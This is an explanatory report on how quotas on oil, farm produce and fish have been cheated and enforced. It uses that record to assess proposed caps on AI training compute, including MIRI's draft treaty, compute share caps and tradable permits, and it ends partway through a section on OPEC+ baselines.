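# What quotas on oil, farm produce and fish show about enforcing limits on AI training compute

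## How quotas work and when cheating pays

A quota is the maximum that one producer may produce, sell or catch in a set period. Oil-exporting states set quotas in barrels, dairy boards in litres of milk and fisheries ministries in tonnes of fish, usually to hold up a price or to keep a fish stock from collapsing. Many producers have exceeded their quotas. Several proposals would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. No such limit is in force, so the closest evidence on whether rival companies and states would comply with one comes from how often producers in these older industries exceeded their quotas, how others found out and what consequences they faced.

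### Why groups want quotas and members exceed them

A group of sellers earns the most when its members agree to act like a single seller. But the economist George Stigler pointed out in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that any member who can secretly break the agreement earns more than by keeping it.

In an invented example, ten producers each sell their quota of 100 units at a profit of $10 a unit, so each earns $1,000. Every extra 100 units sold lowers the profit per unit by $1. If one producer sells 150 units while the others keep to 100, the profit per unit falls to $9.50. The cheat earns $1,425 and the other nine earn $950 each. If all ten sell 150, the profit per unit falls to $5 and each earns $750. Each producer therefore earns more by exceeding the quota, whatever the others do, but they all earn less if everyone exceeds it than if everyone keeps to it.

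Fishing has the same structure, except that catching more fish harms others by reducing the stock as well as the price. The National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999) explains that each user keeps the whole benefit of taking a little more but shares the harm with everyone else, a description that fits any shared resource.

Quota regimes fall into three families, which differ mainly in who enforces the limit. In a cartel, the producers themselves agree on quotas. The best-known case is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). According to the American Economic Association, its member states set production quotas at regular meetings and are then tempted to pump more while the others keep the price up. No court or police force has the authority to make them comply.

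Farm supply management rests on law. In Canada, according to the Library of Parliament (2018), farmers with unstable incomes asked their provincial governments to create marketing boards. These led to a national system that now covers dairy, chicken, turkey and eggs. The system matches production to expected demand and controls imports, since foreign milk would otherwise replace the milk that quotas keep off the market. For milk, the Canadian Dairy Commission's *Supply management in the dairy industry* describes a single national production target, the Total Quota.

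The third family, catch limits, exists mainly to protect the stock. A total allowable catch is the yearly limit for a whole fish stock, and authorities usually divide it into quotas for countries, fleets or single vessels. John Pope writes in *Input and Output Controls*, a chapter of a United Nations guidebook for fishery managers, that if nobody divides the total, every boat races to catch as much as it can before the season closes. Individual quotas end the race, but finer divisions increase the temptation and opportunity to misreport. Pope also warns that a limit has to cover nearly everyone. Several countries once restricted only their larger vessels because they assumed small boats took little, and the small-boat fleet then grew without control.

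Shared limits sometimes hold for a long time at little cost. In parts of Los Angeles County, landowners who pump from the same groundwater basin agreed on shares and had a court approve them. A court-appointed water master publishes every pumper's record each year, and pumpers can sue anyone who takes too much. The National Research Council reports that some of these arrangements had run for more than 40 years with very little overpumping. The public records and access to a court both help, and many quota regimes lack them.

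### Output limits and input limits

An output limit restricts how much producers make or take, measured in barrels, litres or tonnes. An input limit restricts what they use to do it. Pope's examples from fisheries are limits on the number and size of vessels and the days they may spend at sea. In farming the usual input is land, so a rule may cap the acres a farmer plants without limiting the harvest. Training compute is also an input, since governments and the public care about what the finished model can do.

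Even a simple output limit can fail to achieve its purpose. To protect a fish stock, a regime has to limit the catch, meaning all the fish the nets kill. Most regimes instead count landings, the fish that boats bring ashore, because this is easier to administer. Landings exclude the fish that crews throw overboard, which Pope notes can be a substantial share of the catch. A skipper can therefore stay within quota and still take far more fish than the quota was meant to allow.

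### When a fine is enough

Where a state enforces the quota, the standard account of deterrence is Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker argues that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money some other way, rather than because they are a special kind of person.

For a producer who cares only about the average result, this gives a simple rule, here called the fine condition. Cheating pays when

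gain > chance of detection × penalty.

If a producer gains 1 million by cheating and the chance of detection is 5 percent, the fine must exceed 20 million to make cheating unprofitable on average, because one-twentieth of 20 million is 1 million. At a 50 percent chance, the fine must exceed 2 million, and at 1 percent, 100 million. These figures apply when the producer keeps the gain and pays the fine out of it. If the authority also confiscates the gain, the break-even fine in the 5 percent case is 19 million. Becker defines the chance of detection as the share of all offences that end in a conviction, so a violation that inspectors notice but let go does not count as detected.

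Since this rule depends only on the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, a government could apparently save money by firing most of its inspectors and multiplying the fines. Becker finds that this would be the cheapest policy if offenders were indifferent to risk. But he notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks out of proportion. He also cites American statistics on seven kinds of felony, in which the likelihood of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the sentence did. Those statistics cover crimes such as burglary and robbery, not corporate decisions, so the finding carries over only loosely. Multiplying fines also fails when a company cannot pay them, since a firm that owns 5 million can go bankrupt instead of paying 20 million.

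### When rivals can only retaliate

The members of a cartel can punish a cheat by producing more themselves, which floods the market and takes away the profit that made cheating attractive. They rely on this threat because OPEC cannot fine Saudi Arabia, and a secret cartel of companies cannot take a cheating member to court. Whether the threat is enough to deter cheating depends on how soon the punishment would come and how much the cheat cares about the future.

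Let C be a member's profit per period while everyone complies, D its profit while it cheats undetected, and P its profit once the others retaliate. Let k be the number of periods before they detect the cheating. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit next period, so a patient member has a d close to 1. A member that complies for ever earns

C + dC + d²C + … = C/(1 − d).

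A member that cheats collects D for k periods and P ever after, which comes to

[D(1 − d^k) + d^k P]/(1 − d).

Setting the first sum at least as large as the second and rearranging gives the retaliation condition:

d^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The numerator on the right is the extra profit from cheating in each period, and the denominator is the profit the cheat stands to lose when retaliation comes. With D = 15, C = 10 and P = 5, the fraction is 5/10, or one half. The table shows how patient a member must then be. Its last column assumes milder retaliation, which leaves the cheat a profit of 8.

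| Periods before detection (k) | Lowest d that sustains compliance, P = 5 | The same as a highest interest rate per period | Lowest d, P = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 19% | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 6% | 0.97 |

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive the same thresholds for two firms that share a market equally and can respond to a price cut only after a delay. They conclude that even detailed figures on each firm may be of no help if they appear long after the event.

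Slow detection alone is less damaging than the table may suggest. If a period is a month and the interest rate is 1 percent a month, a member with the payoffs in the first example would still comply if detection took 69 months. Expecting the agreement to collapse anyway usually makes members far more impatient than interest rates do. If the same member sees a 5 percent chance each month that the deal collapses for unrelated reasons, its effective discount factor drops from 0.99 to about 0.941. That is just under the 0.944 needed for compliance when detection takes twelve months, so cheating now pays.

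Several factors that Ivaldi and colleagues examine make cheating more attractive by reducing what a firm stands to lose later. These include new competitors, a shrinking market and drastic innovation. A firm that innovates far ahead of its rivals also has less to fear from their retaliation. Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, because each has a smaller share of the market to protect and a larger share to take. In their model, two equal firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to keep colluding, and three need 0.67. Cheating is also more tempting during a boom, because the gain is at its largest while the punishment will come in ordinary times.

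The formula also assumes that the other members will retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement that is hard to assess, because flooding the market hurts the members who retaliate as well as the cheat. Some members prefer to tolerate the cheating. In *A Critique of Cartel Theory* (1979), Thomas Ulen quotes a nineteenth-century railroad president, John Murray Forbes: "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition." A cartel whose members think like Forbes can survive for years even if none of them fully complies with its quota.

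### Telling cheating from bad luck

Stigler saw detection as the central problem, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as a given number. A seller who loses customers cannot easily tell whether a rival has secretly undercut the price or whether the month was just a poor one. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game against someone who may have loaded the die. If a player would lose 15 rounds of 50 by chance, losing 20 could be bad luck, but losing 400 of 1,000 could hardly be.

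Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before a rival would become suspicious. With two sellers and 20 buyers, each of whom returns to the usual seller 95 percent of the time, the cheat could add 6.9 percent to its sales. With 400 buyers, the gain falls to 1.5 percent, because buyers' random switching averages out. With 20 buyers who return only 80 percent of the time, it rises to 12.6 percent. A few large secret deals are also safer for the cheat than many small ones, because a rival may find out about each deal. If each secret discount has a 1 percent chance of being discovered, there is a 63 percent chance that a rival discovers at least one of 100 discounts, and with 1,000 discounts discovery is nearly certain.

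*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models rivals who cannot observe each other's output. They all see the market price, but it also depends on demand, which none of them observes directly. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrain output again. Producing a little extra raises the risk of such a price war, and in equilibrium the expected loss from that added risk exactly cancels the gain.

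In Green and Porter's model, nobody ever cheats. Every price war follows from weak demand, and the members know this. They fight anyway, because cheating would become profitable if low prices went unpunished. The model showed that repeated price wars can sustain a cartel, though economists had usually read them as a sign that it was failing. The result depends on restrictive assumptions: a stable industry, a uniform product and no way to punish one member alone.

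Holding a cartel together in this way is expensive. Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American railroads in the 1880s. At these rates, a cartel whose members never cheat still spends about a fifth of its time in price wars, because it has no reliable count of how much each member shipped.

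With such a count, members can see each other's market shares accurately and don't have to guess from the price whether anyone is cheating. Stigler called inspecting output the ideal method of enforcement where it is cheap and effective, if combined with payments that cancel the gain from exceeding a quota. Legal cartels used inspection widely, but illegal ones had reason to avoid it because it leaves records that antitrust authorities could find.

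### Three ways to measure cheating

Published figures on quota cheating use at least three measures: the share of periods in which a producer exceeds its quota, the average excess over quota as a percentage, and the share of the producer's output that goes unreported. The same industry can appear to cheat little by one measure and a lot by another, as three invented producers with quotas of 100 units a month illustrate.

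| Producer | Share of months over quota, on the official books | Average excess, on the official books | Share of output unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 101 every month and reports it | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Sells 220 in one month, 100 in the other eleven, and reports it | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| Sells 150 every month and reports 100 | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The most quoted figure on OPEC appears in Good Authority's *OPEC, the Phantom Menace*, in which the political scientist Jeff Colgan summarises his own research. He finds that members have exceeded their quotas 96 percent of the time since 1982, when OPEC first set formal quotas. The figure measures how often members overshot, but not by how much. It also depends on how high the quotas were set. The Council on Foreign Relations' *OPEC Paper Tiger* points out, and Colgan accepts, that ministers who expect cheating can set quotas low enough to allow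 for it. In that case, a high cheating rate is a weak sign of failure.

Figures on unreported output have a different weakness, since someone has to estimate what the producers hid. Detected cheating is at best a minimum. Ten proven violations mean 20 in all if inspectors catch half of them and 200 if they catch one in twenty, and inspectors seldom know what share they catch. When inspections double, recorded cheating may rise while actual cheating falls. The historical record of private cartels errs in the other direction, making them look more fragile than they were, because, as Stigler noted, cartels that broke down over price-cutting were more likely to come to light than those that held.

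For these reasons, a cheating rate means little without some facts about the regime that produced it. The first is what officials or members count, since landings can differ from catches, and acreage from harvests. The second is who does the counting, because a producer's own return is only as reliable as the outside check on it. These two facts largely determine how likely cheating is to be detected, and how soon. The others are how much cheating they found and by which measure, what penalty offenders actually paid, which is often smaller than the one in the statute, and whether a member could leave. A Canadian dairy farmer cannot opt out of the milk quota and go on selling milk as before, but a state can withdraw from a cartel or a treaty, and one that would earn more outside than C has no reason to stay, however good the counting.

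## The limits on training compute that have been proposed

A limit on training compute needs a unit that outsiders can count, just as an oil quota needs the barrel. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

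### From chips to operations

FLOP measures a quantity, like barrels. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a speed, like barrels a day, and usually describes a chip or a cluster of chips. Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the quantity from the speed:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds of training.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100 percent because they spend part of their time waiting for data. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates at 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. If 10,000 H100s train a model for 30 days at 40 percent utilisation, they perform about 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

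The estimate depends on the speed assumed for the chip. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) rates the same chip at 133.8 trillion operations a second, about a seventh as fast, because its figure leaves out the circuits that do most of the computation in AI training. Chips also run faster on shorter numbers, so Scher and colleagues would count either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

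A rule also has to define which operations count towards a model's total. In the appendixes to his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes counting all the compute that contributed to the model. If a developer trained a small model on text written by a large one, the small model's total would include the compute that trained the large one. Discarded trial models would not count. Scher and colleagues define a training run more narrowly, as a process that optimises a model's parameters. That definition appears to leave out the compute another model uses to write the training text.

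### Why compute and not capability

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain them. Compute is only a rough guide to those abilities. Casper (2025) quotes two further advantages from earlier work: compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and outsiders can verify it. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), few companies have the computing power needed, which limits the number of places to watch.

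Training a model is also easier to restrict than using it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The model is easy to copy, and a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. If a limit stops the training run, no one has to police the smaller clusters that could have run the model.

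### Thresholds in law

Two laws already use training compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which gives the developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can change the figure without a full vote of the European Parliament. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, and requires large developers of such models to publish a safety framework. An American executive order of 2023 also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the government has since rescinded it.

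A developer that exceeds either threshold may keep training as long as it meets the duties, whereas a compute cap would forbid the training.

### The proposed caps

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley propose the lowest cap. Their draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely. Two other proposals with the same broad aim set caps a thousand times higher: *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to hold off superintelligence for 20 years, and Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compiled the figures for these plans and for the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues in *How to Catch a GPU*.

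| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Lighter duties from | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: licence | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
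| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: reporting | Reporting from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10^25 in the second row as a strict limit, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of an "initial ceiling" that would bring closer scrutiny.

Aguirre's speed limits restrict how much computation a model in use can put into its answers each second. His upper limit, 10^20 FLOP/s, corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Scher and colleagues instead want to keep unmonitored clusters small, so that a forbidden training run would be too slow to be practical. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations at around a million dollars, which many companies could afford. But MIRI calculates that the run would take 730 days on 16 H100s at constant peak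 speed. At 40 percent utilisation, it would take five years.

### What each cap would permit

Under the draft treaty, each member state would have to ban training above 10^24 FLOP by anyone in its jurisdiction, including its own agencies. Some models that people can already download used more than that, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using models that existed before the treaty, and developers could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

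For a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

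Aguirre proposes that the US government first ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, it would require developers to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an international agency to oversee it.

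A cap of 10^27 would not affect most AI development. Bornstein and Bedi wrote in January 2026 that the compute for state-of-the-art language models was rapidly approaching that figure, so at that time only the largest developers were close to the cap.

The thousandfold gap between the caps comes partly from different aims. Aguirre wants to rule out runaway superintelligence, and he would leave human-level systems mainly to liability law and safety regulation. He accepts that a compute limit would probably not prevent those systems unless it were quite low. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

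The choice of threshold also determines what inspectors would have to find. At 40 percent utilisation, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days and 10^25 in a month, but it would need eight years to reach 10^27. MIRI acknowledges that higher thresholds are easier to monitor and that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. It says it gave ease of monitoring little weight.

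None of these numbers could stay fixed for long, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, developers under a fixed cap could do what had previously needed four times as much compute after about fifteen months. At the fastest rate, they could do so after about four months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

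Someone would also need the power to lower the cap. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could do so at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If they disagreed, the old cap would stand even as it became easier to build a dangerous model with less compute than the cap allowed.

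### Capping a share of each company's compute

A newer design limits how a company divides its chips among kinds of work, rather than the size of individual training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in November, proposes that AI companies use no more than 15 percent of their compute for capabilities research from January 2027. The rest could go to serving customers, safety research and other work that does not make AI more capable.

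The definition of capabilities research covers any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes training stronger models, experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data and using a company's own models for any of these. Larsen and Dean admit that the line is hard to draw and has many edge cases. Each company would log its workloads in chip-hours, sort them and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. In the full proposal, companies would publish perhaps every two weeks.

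In the proposal's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research. Under a 15 percent cap, it could return to the same amount of research compute by expanding its total compute a little more than fourfold. The cap therefore slows a company but doesn't set a fixed limit on its research compute, and a company with twice as many chips as its rival can still use twice as much compute for research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to put a more durable regime in place.

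*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a similar rule in August that sets minimums instead. A company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety work, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Because competitors could read that work, few companies would want to use the safety share to develop a commercial advantage, so auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. Another option in the article would make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after training a model before using it for AI research.

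### Permits and chip quotas

Fishers can often trade their quotas. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article from February 2026, Christoph proposes a similar system for compute. A regulator would set a total for all high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need permits for their share. The number of permits needed for each unit of compute would depend on risk. In a hypothetical example, a developer with weak safeguards might need 1.5 and a careful one only 0.8. The regulator would enforce the system through random audits and escalating penalties.

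Christoph does not suggest a figure for the total. He points out that regulators of the European carbon market, on which he bases his scheme, at first handed out too many permits, and the price crashed before they tightened the cap. He also expects developers to split up their workloads to stay below the threshold. The treaty and Aguirre's plan limit the largest model, but Christoph's scheme limits the total amount of high-stakes training, so a rich company could buy up most of the permits and train one very large model.

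Bornstein and Bedi also want tradable permits but would apply them only to inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. They regard a blanket cap on development as harsh and unrealistic, and their aims are lower emissions and a better chance for small companies. In their model, a company chooses its number of operations, x, by weighing performance against cost. Its losses from poor performance are 1/x^k, where k describes how quickly extra computation helps, and each operation costs a. The company then chooses

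x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Once it can also buy or sell permits at a price b per operation, it chooses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

The second number is always smaller. If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as the operation itself, computation falls by 29 percent. If the allocation is fixed, the number of free permits does not affect the result, because a company that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it. But Bornstein and Bedi would give companies more permits as their computation grows, which weakens the incentive to cut back. Their scheme would push companies to use less electricity per operation, but it would not directly restrain the training of a frontier model.

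Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose limiting the supply of hardware. Governments would give each chipmaker a production quota and revoke the licences of those that exceeded it. They name OPEC as one inspiration, though its members have a record of exceeding their quotas. Another is the American farm law of 1933, which used subsidies and penalties to get farmers to grow less. A quota on chips would slow the growth of computing power for every purpose, including those the other proposals try to protect.

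### Political support so far

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Lifland and colleagues, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the means to slow down, and the quoted request includes no limit or date.

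Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would prefer the government to first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, then push companies to move resources elsewhere only if they crossed a threshold. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and suggested building up to the treaty in stages.

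### The case against a cap

Opponents' first objection is that a cap would delay the benefits of more advanced AI, which the Institute for Progress says could include faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The size of the loss depends heavily on the cap's design. The treaty would keep existing models available, and a share cap would move computing power towards customers, so the main loss would be whatever a new generation of models could have done. Nobody can estimate that with much confidence, and the same uncertainty about future models leads MIRI to want a low cap.

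A second objection is that a cap gives the lead to any rival that has not signed up to it. It rests on the view, which Bornstein and Bedi attribute to the White House among others, that a country needs unimpeded AI development to protect its security. Scher and colleagues largely agree where one country acts alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that under a pact between the two countries without global enforcement, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

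Lifland and colleagues reply that even if only America slowed down, China would be held back somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and can steal American methods. This would reduce America's disadvantage from slowing down alone, but a rival could still continue its own research. A cap on one country therefore needs a different justification from a cap on all the leading developers, which requires each side to believe the compute figures the other reports.

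Critics also fear what governments would do with their enforcement powers. The draft treaty would gather AI chips into monitored facilities, give officials access to training code and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but answer that the present course is worse, since a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave the most powerful technology in the world in the hands of one to ten people. They assume that superintelligence is near enough, and controllable enough, for that to happen. Someone who doubts either point has less reason to accept the surveillance. Lower caps also require more surveillance. Inspectors could concentrate on a handful of companies if the cap were 10^27 FLOP, while the treaty's 16-chip limit would affect anyone with about $500,000 of hardware.

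## OPEC: quotas among states with no one to enforce them

Five oil-exporting countries founded OPEC in Baghdad in 1960 and modelled it on the Texas Railroad Commission, an American state agency that limited oil output. They had little control over their output at first, because foreign companies made most production decisions until the 1970s. OPEC first gave its members formal quotas in 1982. Its ministers decide by consensus, so any member can block a quota it dislikes.

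In 2016 OPEC made a pact with Russia, Kazakhstan and other exporters, forming a wider group called OPEC+. Some members have no quota. Connelly (2026), in *What Does the UAE's Departure Mean for OPEC+?*, notes that Iran has been exempt since 2016, Libya since 2017 and Venezuela since 2019. These three pumped 5.7 million of the group's 42.4 million barrels a day in February 2026, according to figures in *UAE calls time on Opec to chart its own path* (Halabi, Itayim and Calik).

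### How outsiders count the oil

A member over quota has a reason to under-report its output. OPEC therefore judges compliance by "secondary sources", a group of trade publications and consultancies that estimate each country's production independently. It averages their estimates and publishes the averages every month beside the members' own figures. The estimators cannot inspect the wells, so they rely on evidence such as tanker movements and reports from industry contacts. The members also choose which sources to use, and in 2022 OPEC+ dropped the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries had set up.

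These counts can expose a large excess but not a small one. For the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in February 2026, Halabi and colleagues give 3.53 million barrels a day, while figures from OPEC's secondary sources in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) imply about 3.4 million. The first figure is 3.5 percent above the country's March target of 3.41 million, and the second is almost exactly on target.

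The result also depends on what the estimators count. Johnston (2026) points out in *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)* that Saudi Arabia reported notably higher production for October than its "supply to market", the quantity used in OPEC's official estimates. The two figures can differ when a country puts some of the oil it pumps into storage.

### What happens to a member that overproduces

OPEC+ asks a member that has exceeded its quota to submit a compensation schedule, a month-by-month plan to pump below quota until it has made up the excess. In March 2026, Kazakhstan exceeded its quota by 350,000 barrels a day, or nearly 11 million barrels over the month. It could make up the excess by pumping about 36,000 barrels a day below its quota for ten months.

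A member that exceeds its quota and then keeps to its schedule of later cuts pays no fine. It sells the extra oil early and cuts back later, so it comes out ahead if the price falls in the meantime. No one can make it keep to the schedule. Iraq and Kazakhstan both submitted schedules in 2024, yet Kazakhstan was far above its quota again in 2025. Connelly calls Iraq a chronic offender. The other ministers can complain at meetings and point to the published figures, but they can do little else short of flooding the market.

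That threat rests mainly on Saudi Arabia, which has the most spare capacity. In 1985 and 1986 it stopped limiting its output to support the price and set out to win back market share. It flooded the market again in 2020, after Russia refused to make deeper cuts. The UAE joined in, and its output peaked at 4 million barrels a day, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s Oil Output Surged to Record High in June, IEA Says* (2026). Because flooding the market hurts every exporter, it is a poor response to one member exceeding its quota by a few hundred thousand barrels.

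Compliance figures can also look good for reasons unrelated to obedience. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The table shows six members' output in millions of barrels a day, using figures from Halabi and colleagues.

| Member | February output | March output | March target | March output against target |
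|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.88 | 7.00 | 10.10 | −31% |
| Russia | 9.00 | 9.32 | 9.57 | −3% |
| Iraq | 4.23 | 1.70 | 4.27 | −60% |
| UAE | 3.53 | 1.90 | 3.41 | −44% |
| Kuwait | 2.59 | 1.17 | 2.58 | −55% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.44 | 1.92 | 1.57 | +22% |

The 18 members with targets produced 24 percent less than their combined target in March, but only because the Gulf exporters could not ship their oil. Output in Kazakhstan, which exports by other routes, rose from 8 percent below its March target in February to 22 percent above it in March.

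In February Saudi Arabia, the country best able to punish overproduction, pumped 780,000 barrels a day more than its March target. Some of the excess may have gone into storage, since this figure measures oil at the wellhead. By October, according to Johnston, Iraq was pumping over 300,000 barrels a day more than in February. That suggests Iraq was producing at least 4.5 million barrels a day, against a March target of 4.27 million, although OPEC+ had raised some targets in between.

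### Do the quotas change what members pump?

Colgan, the political scientist cited earlier, ran four tests of whether OPEC restrains its members. In the first, he found that countries' output grew at almost the same rate in the five years before they joined as in the five years after. Levi, in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, doubts that this proves much, because countries tend to join when their oil industries are starting to grow quickly. Without OPEC, their output might have grown even faster.

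The second test compared monthly production with quotas from 1982 to 2009 and found that the group as a whole was over its quota in 96 percent of months. The nine principal members exceeded their quotas by 10 percent on average, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's entire output in 2009. When a member did stay within its quota, it was often because of a strike or an accident.

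Colgan raises the possibility that ministers set quotas 10 percent too low because they expect cheating. If so, output should still rise and fall with the quotas, but in his third test it hardly did. Changes in quotas explained at most 1.8 percent of the month-to-month variation in the nine members' output, and only Libya and Algeria individually showed a statistically significant link. Levi finds this more persuasive than the cheating rate. However, members may adjust their output before a meeting because they can guess what it will decide, and a month-by-month comparison would miss that.

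The fourth test compared members with non-members. Colgan calculated the depletion rate, yearly production divided by proven reserves, of 42 oil-producing countries. OPEC members deplete their reserves more slowly than other producers. But they also tend to have large reserves per inhabitant, so they can fund themselves without pumping fast, and some have a poor investment climate that keeps oil companies away. Once Colgan controlled for these and a few other differences, including wars and sanctions, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. Saudi Arabia came closest to being an exception, which fits the view that it restrains its output for its own reasons.

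Levi's main objection is that a government which has decided to hold back its oil industry has little reason to create a good investment climate. If OPEC membership encourages that decision, Colgan's method removes part of the effect he is trying to measure. In their exchange *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan replies that the leaders of Nigeria, Ecuador, Venezuela and Iraq have repeatedly said they want to produce more. Levi answers that this is not evidence about the richer Gulf members, whose restraint is in dispute.

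They also disagree about how much uncertainty to accept. Levi points out that Colgan's results still allow about 75 percent confidence that membership reduces output, where 50 percent would mean having no idea. Political scientists usually ask for at least 90 percent, but Levi thinks a policymaker would be unwise to ignore odds of 75 percent. Colgan estimated how large the effect would be if it were real. Members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 percent less than his model predicted, which came to 1.6 million barrels a day in 2009, or 2 percent of the world market. He thinks this would raise the long-run price by a few percent at most. Levi replies that an average over three decades could hide periods of much stronger restraint.

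Other economists see more cooperation. James Smith concludes that OPEC members cooperate far more than ordinary rivals would, though less than a perfect cartel. Colgan objects that studies in this field usually look at how members' output moves together, which could also happen because they all respond to the same market. James Griffin and Weiwen Xiong find that punishing cheats is profitable for Saudi Arabia, which would make its threat to flood the market believable. Hamed Ghoddusi and colleagues find that capacity limits prevent much of the cheating, since a member already pumping all it can cannot pump more.

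These findings could all be true if Saudi Arabia holds back its own oil and occasionally punishes the others, while most of the others pump about what they would have pumped anyway. Most members would then give up little by belonging, which would help to explain why OPEC lasted so long with so much cheating. Members may also stay for the diplomatic benefits. Colgan found that OPEC members receive diplomatic missions from about nine more countries than similar oil producers do. After fifteen years outside OPEC, Ecuador rejoined in 2007 and gained eighteen new embassies or consulates within five years.

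His data stop before OPEC+ existed, so they cannot show whether the larger group restrains its members any better.

### Capacity and the fight over baselines

OPEC+ calculates each member's quota from a baseline meant to reflect how much the country can produce. When the group agrees to cut output, each member cuts from its baseline, so a higher baseline means a higher quota.

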